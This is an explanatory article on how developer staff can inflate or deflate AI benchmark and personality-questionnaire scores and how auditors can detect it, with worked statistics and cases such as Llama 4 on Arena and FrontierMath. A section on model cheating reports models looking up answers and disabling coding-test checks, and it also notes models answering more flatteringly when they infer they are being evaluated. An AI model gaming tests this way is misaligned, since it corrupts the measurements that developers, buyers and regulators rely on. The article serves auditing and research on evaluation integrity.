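# Altered AI Test Results: How Developers' Staff Can Change Capability and Personality Scores, and How Organisations Audit for It

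## What a test result consists of and what counts as altering it

Companies that build AI systems test them before release and publish the scores. Usually a company's own staff choose the tests, run them and write up the results, which the company then relies on partly to sell the system. An alteration is any undisclosed act by staff that makes a reported result differ from what the stated test of the stated model would give. Judging whether someone has altered a score requires knowing what goes into it, which is more than a single percentage shows.

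A capability test measures what a system can do, and testers usually score it as the share of tasks solved. In a personality test, testers use a questionnaire or a set of scenarios to try to measure a system's stable tendencies, such as agreeableness, flattery or political slant. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using "propensity" to mean how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

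Each question or task in a test is an item. One item in ARC-AGI-3, a capability test made up of small puzzle games, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The model receives each frame of the game as text, without instructions, and has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. It scores better if it needs fewer moves, but it isn't told this. An item in a personality questionnaire might be the statement "I change my answer when someone insists that I am wrong", which the model rates from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). An item can also be a scenario, in which testers watch what the model does instead of asking it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave its models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible and counted how often a model went beyond the target it had permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for that model, reports that the older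 GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did.

### What stands behind "99.9%"

The same announcement credits Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, quotes Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, as saying that any such number reflects the checkpoint, the configuration, the harness and the grading. A published result also depends on the test items, the choice among runs and how the company words the result.

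A checkpoint is one saved version of a model, and a developer may have many under the same product name. OpenAI notes that the version of Sol it tested differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT's chat window. On two tests, the scores OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. Outsiders can struggle to tell which model they are using. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes professional testers of Claude Fable 5 who could not readily tell whether a lesser model had answered under the same name.

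The configuration is the group of settings under which the model takes the test. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the tester's text), the number of attempts, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The harness is the software that presents the items, gives the model its tools and collects its answers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, ran Astra at six levels of effort in two harnesses and published all twelve scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

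| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol worked out each game afresh at every move, because the official harness discarded its reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The table also shows that settings interact. Effort makes a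 very large difference to Astra's score in the standard harness and almost none in the adapter, so nobody can say how much a setting changes a score without saying which other settings were on.

A score depends on which items the test contains and which of them the tester actually ran. Astra's 99.9% comes from a semi-private set of games, not from the public ones that anybody can practise on. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified on two earlier models, because of infrastructure trouble. Readers also need to know the number of items to work out how precise a score is. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that OpenAI's documentation for Astra left out that number for its in-house test of hallucination (the making of false statements).

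The grader marks the answers, and it can be a person, a program or another model. In ARC-AGI-3, a program compares the model's number of actions with a human baseline, the median count among people who finished the same level. Astra's 99.9% therefore reflects how its action counts compared with that baseline, not the share of games it solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on this scale. For a medical test in the Astra announcement, OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5.4, to mark the answers of Anthropic's models. This is common practice, but Epoch AI warns that the choice of grading model can shift a score considerably.

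A run is one complete execution of a test on one checkpoint in one configuration. Somebody then decides which run to report. OpenAI took the highest figure from the right-hand column of the table, and it disclosed the rule beneath its own tables: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." But most people read the published sentence, which gives the name of the test and the number, while the harness is given in a footnote.

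### Who relies on the number, and who gains if it moves

Buyers use AI test results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards institute, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Investors rely on scores as well. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, rated the durability of Anthropic's competitive advantage at 9.0 and supported the rating with a 10.6-point lead over OpenAI on one coding benchmark. Regulators have begun to write requirements for the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks that a developer's evaluations be valid and reproducible. Inside the company, the people who decide whether to release a model use the same kind of evidence.

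Few of these readers can check the results they are given. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the present arrangement as companies "checking their own homework", and observes that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

For most capability tests, the temptation is to raise the score. A place at the top of a leaderboard helps to win customers and sometimes to hire engineers, as Forlini notes, and OpenAI may be heading for a stock market listing in 2027. For tests of dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive to lower the score. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after internal tests in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's own safety framework then required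 it to slow development until it had the right protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms the critical rating and a delay to parts of the model's development and release. At launch, Astra refused the more advanced security tasks, including some that paying customers wanted it to do. A lower score would have let OpenAI avoid both the delay and these refusals. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI lowered the results, and the company reported the rating even though it led to the delay.

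Lowering a score can take little effort. One of OpenAI's tests asks a model to exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser. Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when, according to OpenAI, it ran into fewer limits. A tester who wanted a dangerous model to look safer could leave the limit in place without disclosing it. The lower figure would also help a marketing department, since Astra's 39.0% looks more impressive beside 5.5% than beside 11.5%. Staff can therefore have a reason to lower an older model's or a competitor's score, even on a test where they want their own new model to do well.

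### Variation, selection, alteration and fabrication

Honest variation is change in a score that occurs without any wrongdoing. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with one model on GPQA Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw swings of that size even when it kept the implementation the same. Such swings are unsurprising with so few questions. For a score near 77% on 198 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in a measured score) is the square root of 0.77 × 0.23 / 198, or about 3 percentage points. The computers running the test also add some variation. Anthropic found that a momentary jump in memory use can kill a task that would otherwise have succeeded.

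Honest mistakes don't count as altering a result either, especially when the developer corrects them publicly. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a dated list of changes. One correction changed the effort level listed for Fable's best result on a test from "max" to "high".

Some of what companies call noise comes from choices rather than chance. When Forlini asked about figures that had changed around Astra's launch, OpenAI replied that most evaluations have noise of a few points "based on the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run" (a scaffold is a harness). Only the variation between runs is chance, because someone chooses the checkpoint and the harness. The choice of harness can change a score by far more than a few points. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI puts the difference between harnesses at up to 11% for one model and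 15% for another.

Undisclosed selection occurs when staff have several genuine results and publish the one they like without mentioning the others. Suppose a team runs a test five times, chance moves each score by about 3 points, and the team reports only the highest. On average, the published score will be about 3.5 points too high, even though every run was real.

Disclosing how a score was produced helps, but it does not always prevent misleading comparisons. In its table of results, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol. Both numbers are true, but Astra's came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts the like-for-like comparison at 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. A footnote disclosed Astra's harness, but The Next Web still repeated the mismatched pair in its launch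 coverage, as it now admits. There is a decent argument for using the adapter, because it is closer to how customers run the model. But ARC Prize now treats the two harnesses as measuring different things, so it is misleading to compare one model's score on the adapter with another's on the standard harness.

Staff alter a result when they change something that goes into it but leave the published description the same. They might delete items the model failed, loosen the grader, or test a specially tuned checkpoint and report its score under the released model's name. Critics accused Meta of the last of these with Llama 4 in 2025, and Meta denied it. Fabricating a result means reporting a score that no test produced, as when a run crashes the night before a launch and an employee enters the expected score.

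American rules on research misconduct offer a useful comparison, although they cover federally supported health research and not AI companies' launch posts. The Office of Research Integrity (2024) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification includes manipulating materials or processes, and also "changing or omitting data or results" so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct. Because falsification includes omitting results, selecting them is not automatically a milder offence than changing them. If a company states that a score comes from a single run when it was the best of five, the selection is an alteration, because a single run would not on average have given that score. If the company does not state the number of runs, the case is harder and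 depends largely on what a reasonable reader would have assumed.

### When the model does the cheating

A score can also be wrong because the model cheated on the test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it was built, in a way that undermines the measurement. Their examples include models that looked up answers on the internet and models that switched off the checks in a coding test. On one hacking benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating.

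Staff tampering is done by employees, whereas a model can inflate its score by cheating even when every employee behaves properly. The remedy for model cheating is to repair the test. The two can look alike from outside because both leave a high score that the model's real ability does not explain. Both can also occur in the same case, as when an employee sees in the logs that the model copied its answers and chooses to publish the score anyway.

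### The questions for an audit

An auditor has to establish which checkpoint of which model produced the result, and whether that is the model named in the published sentence. The auditor also needs to know which items, harness, configuration and grader staff actually used, how many runs there were, including abandoned ones, and why this run was published. Answering the questions about runs requires an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of runs, changes and approvals that shows any later edits.

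The auditor also needs to know who made the decisions behind a result. Forlini reports that separate research teams at OpenAI calculate their own metrics and pass them to a central team for publication, so several people may have contributed to one figure. The certifier, who signs a statement that the result is valid, may have seen only the last step.

The final question is whether the result recurs. The direct way to find out is a re-run, in which someone who did not produce the original result repeats the test. There is already some evidence that Astra's 99.9% recurs, because ARC Prize, an outside body, got between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort levels with the adapter. A lucky run is therefore a poor explanation of that score, and the harness is a much better one.

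## Where staff can change a capability score, and the cases on record

Staff can change a capability score by choosing the checkpoint, the test items, the number of attempts, the grader, which runs to keep and the settings for competitors' models. Most of these changes leave a trace in records the developer already has, such as logs, saved answers and computing bills. The best-documented cases involve the choice of checkpoint.

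### Llama 4: one checkpoint on the leaderboard, another for the public

An employee can submit one checkpoint for testing while the company releases another. Every answer and mark in the log may be genuine, but if the log records a hash of the tested checkpoint (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes at all), it will not match the hash of the released model. Someone without access to the log can test the released model and see whether the score drops.

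Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Maverick quickly took second place on Arena, then known as LMArena or Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations do. A model rated 50 points above another wins about 57% of their head-to-head votes, and one rated 100 points above wins about 64%.

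Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers noticed in Meta's documentation that the company had tuned this version for conversation and that it was not available to the public. Within days, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as Arena expected developers to (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena tightened the policy and released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head battles.

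Those battles contained long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In Arena's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth. Arena then added the version that people could download, which Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* identifies as Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. By 12 April it stood in 32nd place. The Decoder points out that the scores of neighbouring models often differ very little, so the fall of 30 places overstates the difference between the two versions. Still, anyone who picked Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one Arena had ranked there.

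Meta admitted using the experimental version. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, optimised for chat, also did well on Arena. Meta denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test items. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, called that "simply not true" and attributed the models' uneven quality to outside services that had not finished setting them up. Forlini describes the denial more broadly, saying Meta denied raising its scores by publishing results from an internal version. That is hard to reconcile with the launch post.

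Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit", and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was senior enough to have heard what happened, but his account may be second-hand, since he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. Nor is he impartial, as he was leaving on poor terms to launch his own company. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise scores in several areas. Meta did not admit that much in either the launch post or the spokesperson's statement.

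Whether Meta altered a result depends on the score. Its Arena rating of 1417 was misleading, but Meta disclosed in the same sentence that the rating belonged to an experimental version. The Verge notes that the submission did not explicitly break Arena's rules. If LeCun is right about the other benchmarks, those scores were altered, because Meta published them simply as Maverick's.

### A profile that no single model has

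Using a different checkpoint for each test can make a model look good at everything. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, observe that a developer typically ends up with several candidate versions that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. Suppose there are three, with these invented scores:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
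| Checkpoint A | 80 | 62 | 55 | 65.7 |
| Checkpoint B | 71 | 70 | 58 | 66.3 |
| Checkpoint C | 68 | 60 | 72 | 66.7 |
| Best score on each test | 80 | 70 | 72 | 74.0 |

The last row describes a model that does not exist, and its average is more than seven points above that of the best real checkpoint. Chance plays no part in this example. Re-running any one test on the checkpoint that produced its score would confirm the score, so an auditor has to compare the hashes across all the tests in a results table.

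OpenAI also puts results from different configurations in one table, because it reports the highest score at any effort setting. This is milder than reporting results from an unreleased checkpoint, which customers can't use, because OpenAI discloses its rule and customers can usually change the effort setting.

### Private variants on Arena

Singh and colleagues mainly studied how often developers tested several versions on Arena before choosing one. A developer could leave the scores of its rejected variants unpublished. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected a sample of battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the developer behind each hidden name. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from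 Google. Arena's separate vision leaderboard had another 16 from Meta, bringing the company's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues then tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and say their doubts began when Arena seemed to be showing Cohere's model to voters less often than proprietary ones.

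They also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many variants. The body of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary at the start of the same section still gives about 100 points for 10.

Arena disputes both the size of the gain and the charge of secrecy. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also objects that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. Arena did promise that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until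 2,000 votes had come in after release.

Arena had earlier replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This disappointed Willison, because a company could still test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

How much a developer gains by picking the highest score depends on how many variants it tried and how much chance moves each score. When a model solves half the items on a 400-item test, its score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If a developer runs ten equally good variants on such a test, each score is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest score is too low only if all ten are, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

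If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the average error of the highest score is the standard error multiplied by

∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where N is the number of variants, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ is the share of the curve lying below x. The integral runs over all values of x. For ten variants it comes to 1.54, so the published score is on average 1.54 × 2.5, or about 3.8 points, too high.

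| Variants tried | Average excess, in standard errors | Average excess in points, if the standard error is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.6 |

The first few extra variants add the most to the score. Going from one to ten adds 3.8 points, while going from ten to fifty adds less than two. When all the variants answer the same items, an auditor should use a standard error that measures how much the scores of equally good variants differ on those items. This is usually smaller than the standard error calculated from the number of items alone, because an easy set of items raises all the scores together and leaves no difference for the developer to select on.

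The same arithmetic applies to the dispute over Arena. The two identical copies' scores had margins of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, so Arena is right that the 17-point gap between the copies is noise. But a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average, and one who publishes the highest of 27 gains about 21. The standard error falls with more votes, and Arena's estimate of an 11-point gain after 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5.

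The simulated gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points between variants. Voting noise would produce a far smaller spread, so most of the gain must come from variants that voters really do like better. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending Arena's position, separates real preference from luck. It argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, whereas a score inflated only by luck falls as new users vote.

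I think that is a good argument only when the company releases the variant that won, which Meta did not do.

Most capability tests also use a fixed set of items and collect no new votes, so a lucky score stays published until someone repeats the test.

This kind of selection shows up in the company's run log, which lists more variants than the write-up does. The auditor needs the complete list, including the variants that did badly.

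### Test items in the training data

A model that has seen a test's items and answers in training can recall the answers instead of solving the items. This often happens by accident, because people post test items online and developers train on text from the web. An employee can also add the items to the training data on purpose. In both cases, the training files contain copies or close paraphrases of the items, and the model does noticeably better on those items than on new ones of the same difficulty.

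Training on material that merely resembles the test is harder to find. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on data mixtures that were 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena-style prompts, the share of comparisons the model won rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that the result does not carry over to human votes on the live site, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as its judge. The objection is fair, but many capability tests are fixed sets of prompts with an automatic grader. A search for copied test items would not detect this kind of training, so an auditor would have to ask where the training data came from and why staff added it.

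### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The developer may also have the test items because it paid for them. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to avoid leaked items. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reports that earlier models had scored less than 2%. The public learned only around the time of OpenAI's announcement that the company had funded FrontierMath.

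Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions for all but a set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finishing that set when it wrote the clarification, so nobody had used it to check the o3 score. The contract also barred Epoch AI from publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement without its permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with them.

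Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained on the FrontierMath material directly or indirectly. Meyer reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, responding to the wider criticism, said there was a verbal agreement not to use the material in training. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. Epoch AI's lead on the project believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test on the held-back problems.

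Access to test items can help a developer even if it never trains on them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI could have used the problems to check a second model that judges steps of reasoning, though it does not claim that this happened. In the comments, a mathematician who had contributed problems thought that training on them was unlikely and against OpenAI's interests, but worried more that staff could run the test whenever they liked and keep whatever improved the score. Another commenter replied that OpenAI could easily have hired mathematicians to write a similar private set.

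That reply addresses whether OpenAI gained an advantage in building better models, but leaves open whether the score is comparable with other companies' scores. Choosing methods by their results on particular problems tends to raise the score on those problems most. This is the same selection effect as picking the best of ten variants, but spread over months of development.

The arrangement was a conflict of interest, and its late disclosure made it worse. But the arrangement does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, tuned its methods to them or misreported the result. Later scores show that a model can do well without such access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, yet Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has scored 83% on this hardest tier, against 97.6% for OpenAI's Astra. Those results come from much newer models, so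 they can't show whether OpenAI did any of this with o3.

Comparing o3's scores on the problems with known solutions and on the 50 held-back ones would be a more direct check, provided the two sets are equally hard. It would not detect a small advantage, because at a score near 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is about 6 points.

### Extra attempts

If a model solves an item 30% of the time, and staff let it try five times and count any success, it will pass that item 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵, if the attempts are independent). Many tests legitimately allow several attempts, but the score is altered if the company reports it as the result of a single attempt. The log will contain more than one answer for each item or, if someone has deleted the extras, the computing bill will be too large for the number of answers that remain.

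### A more lenient grader

Small changes to the marking rules can raise one model's score much more than another's. The testing company Artificial Analysis initially marked Llama 4's multiple-choice answers wrong if they were worded "The best answer is A". When it began accepting that wording, Scout's score on the company's combined index rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50, The Decoder reports. Artificial Analysis made this correction openly and for good reason, but an employee who wanted to favour one model could make the same kind of change after seeing which rule helped it.

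Staff can also raise a score by correcting only the grading mistakes that lowered it. Suppose a grader marks 300 answers right and 200 wrong on a 500-item test, and 4% of the marks in each group are mistaken. Then 12 answers marked right are actually wrong and 8 marked wrong are actually right, so the true score is 296 out of 500, or 59.2%. If staff check only the answers marked wrong, they will correctly change those 8 marks but report a score of 61.6%, which is 2.4 percentage points too high.

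Saved answers make this fairly easy to investigate. The auditor can mark them again with the published grader and check whether staff reviewed successes as well as failures. The answer key also needs its own version number. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after the update are not from quite the same test.

### Runs and items that disappear

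It can be reasonable to discard a test run when the testing software crashes. But if staff decide whether a run counts after seeing its score, they can discard a low-scoring run as a "technical failure" and keep a high-scoring run with the same fault. This can leave gaps in the run numbers, or computing time that nobody can match to a result.

Dropping individual items works in the same way. A model that solves 350 of 500 items scores 70%. If staff drop 23 of the items it failed, it scores 350 out of 477, or 73.4%. The published number of items may reveal the change. The score itself may also reveal it, because when each item is marked right or wrong and the model takes the test once, the score must equal a whole number of items divided by the total.

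The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for the private test. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of 41 and Fable 5.1's 83% to 34 of 41. A reported 84% would not match any whole number of problems, so an auditor would want to know how many runs or items it was based on. A score that does match is consistent with the stated test, but it could still be made up.

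### Competitors' scores, and figures that change after publication

A company can also improve its position in a comparison table by testing competitors' models with less effort, a weaker harness or a shorter time limit. The signs are settings that differ between rows, or a competitor's score well below what the competitor itself or an independent tester reports.

OpenAI's launch of Astra in September 2026 shows how hard such changes can be to interpret. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement from the same afternoon. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. On 41 problems, that is four fewer correct answers, then two more. The score of OpenAI's own older model, Sol, fell from 83% to 80.5% and then returned to 83%, while Astra's stayed the same. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%.

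For a few hours, the mathematics comparison made Astra look better than the first version had. Other edits went the opposite way, with two Anthropic models gaining between one and two points on a medical test. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of each model's performance. It usually takes competitors' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself, so a changed figure may mean only that someone switched sources. The archived copies show what changed and roughly when, but only OpenAI's internal records could show why. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes are common, and that he would like companies to report what was different about the test whenever they revise a score.

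### Changes, traces and checks

Staff can use most of these methods in reverse to make a dangerous ability look weaker. This leaves largely the same traces.

| Change | Trace | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a different checkpoint from the released one | Hashes that do not match; a lower score for the released model | Compare the hashes, then re-run the test on the released model |
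| Publishing the best of many variants | More variants in the log than in the write-up | Get the full list of variants and scores; repeat the winner's test on fresh items |
| Using a different checkpoint for each test | Several hashes behind one column of results | Compare hashes across the whole table |
| Training on test items | Copies or paraphrases in the training files; weaker results on new items | Search the training data; test on unpublished items of equal difficulty |
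| Tuning to a test the developer can see | Frequent use of the test during development; contracts that give access to answers | Review access records and funding; test on items the developer has never held |
| Allowing extra attempts | Several answers per item, or unexplained computing time | Count the answers and compare them with the computing bill |
| Loosening the grader | Edits to marking rules after results came in; reviews of failures only | Re-mark all saved answers with the published grader |
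| Dropping runs or items | Gaps in run numbers; a smaller total; a score that fits no whole number of items | Account for every run that staff started and every item in the test |
| Testing competitors in weaker settings | Different configurations between rows; scores below those published elsewhere | Re-run the models under matched settings |
| Editing a figure after publication | Differences between archived copies | Match each version of the figure to a run and a recorded reason |

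## How personality scores can be shifted, and how to check them

An auditor who doubts a capability score can mark the saved answers again with the published key. A personality questionnaire has no such key, because there is no correct rating for a statement such as "Respect others". To check a personality score, the auditor has to find out what instructions the model received before it answered and whether it behaves as its answers suggest.

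### How a model takes a questionnaire

Most of these questionnaires come from human psychology. A common kind measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The Big Five Inventory has 44 items that the respondent rates from 1 to 5. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave it to several models in *The Personality Trap*.

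The harness typically sends the model one statement at a time, explains what each number means and tells it to reply only with a number. A program then averages the ratings for each trait. Suppose a model gives 5 to "Respect others", 2 to "Get back at others" and 3 to "Contradict others". The last two statements count against agreeableness, so the program subtracts each of those ratings from 6, which turns the 2 into a 4 and leaves the 3 unchanged. The model's agreeableness score is (5 + 4 + 3) / 3, or 4.0.

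Sometimes a model refuses to rate a statement or replies with a sentence instead of a number. Staff need a rule for such replies, and a loose rule lets them change the average, for instance by asking again until they get a number they like.

An employee could shift the result more easily by adding the test's statements, which are often public, to the training data with the desired ratings. Or they could add one sentence to the system prompt, which takes a few seconds. The ratings alone would not reveal either change, because a model that really was very agreeable might produce the same ones.

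### One sentence can move every trait

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far a single instruction moves a personality score. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They invented 50 personas, each with a set level of every Big Five trait, and described each one to the models in five sentences. Each model then filled in a personality questionnaire as each persona would. The prompt told the model to be as honest as possible in one condition and to give "a really good impression" in the other, and was otherwise identical.

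For each model and trait, the researchers calculated an effect size:

d = mean(Δ) / SD(Δ)

Here Δ is a persona's score under the good-impression instruction minus its score under the honest one, and the mean and standard deviation are taken across the 50 personas. For neuroticism the sign is reversed, so a positive d always means a move towards the answer people find more attractive. The value of d depends on both the average size of the shift and how much it varies between personas. If scores rise by 0.6 on average and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, d is 2.0. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the same average rise gives a d of 0.5.

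Across nine models and five traits, all 45 effect sizes measured with rating scales were positive and statistically significant. The shifts were about as large as those psychologists see when they tell people to fake their answers to a questionnaire.

Okada and colleagues put the instruction to fake in the user's message. An employee who wanted to hide it would more likely use the system prompt, which a reader of the published questionnaire never sees. Because the researchers gave the instruction themselves, their experiment shows how far a score can be shifted but is not evidence that any company's staff have shifted one. They also did not test whether an auditor could find a hidden instruction.

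A model's answers can also shift in the same direction without instruction. Amidei and colleagues describe earlier work by Aadesh Salecha and others, in which several families of models gave more flattering answers about themselves on Big Five tests once they could infer that they were being evaluated. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. An auditor who sees only the scores could easily mistake it for mild tampering.

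Some human questionnaires include items to catch respondents who present themselves too favourably. The short Eysenck questionnaire, which Amidei and colleagues also used, has a six-item "lie" scale for this. The scale offers little protection against staff, who can read the six items and instruct the model how to answer them too.

### Whether behaviour moves with the score

A persona in the prompt might change how the model acts as well as how it describes itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models completed the Big Five Inventory, a self-control questionnaire, and tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and flattery. In the flattery task, a model first answered a moral dilemma. It then saw the same dilemma preceded by a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded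 whether it switched sides. They ran each test 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three levels of randomness in the model's choice of words.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so some of these links are probably real. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that studies of humans would predict, which is close to the 50% expected by chance, so an auditor can't use those studies to predict the direction of a link.

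The researchers then added a persona that described the model as agreeable, and tested whether they could detect the persona from a model's scores. Self-reported agreeableness predicted the persona, with a coefficient of 3.95. The coefficient for flattery was only 0.03, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.67).

These are logistic regression coefficients, not questionnaire points. A coefficient of 3.95 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in agreeableness multiplies the odds that the persona is on by e^3.95, or about 52. For flattery, the multiplier is 1.03. The ratio between the two coefficients means little, because the self-report analysis used all six trait scores and the flattery analysis used only flattery.

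The result for flattery also depended on how the researchers worded the persona. They tried three methods from earlier studies, and the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The highest values were statistically significant, so a persona can affect behaviour, though far less than it affects self-description.

Newer models may be more consistent. For Qwen3 235B, one of the larger models in the study, the links ran in the human direction 82% of the time, clearly more often than the 50% expected by chance. The figures for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) were not distinguishable from chance. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and now lead the field.

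A gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour is normal, so auditors can't treat it as evidence of tampering. Han and colleagues found this gap in models whose scores nobody had any reason to falsify.

### Choosing between equally attractive statements

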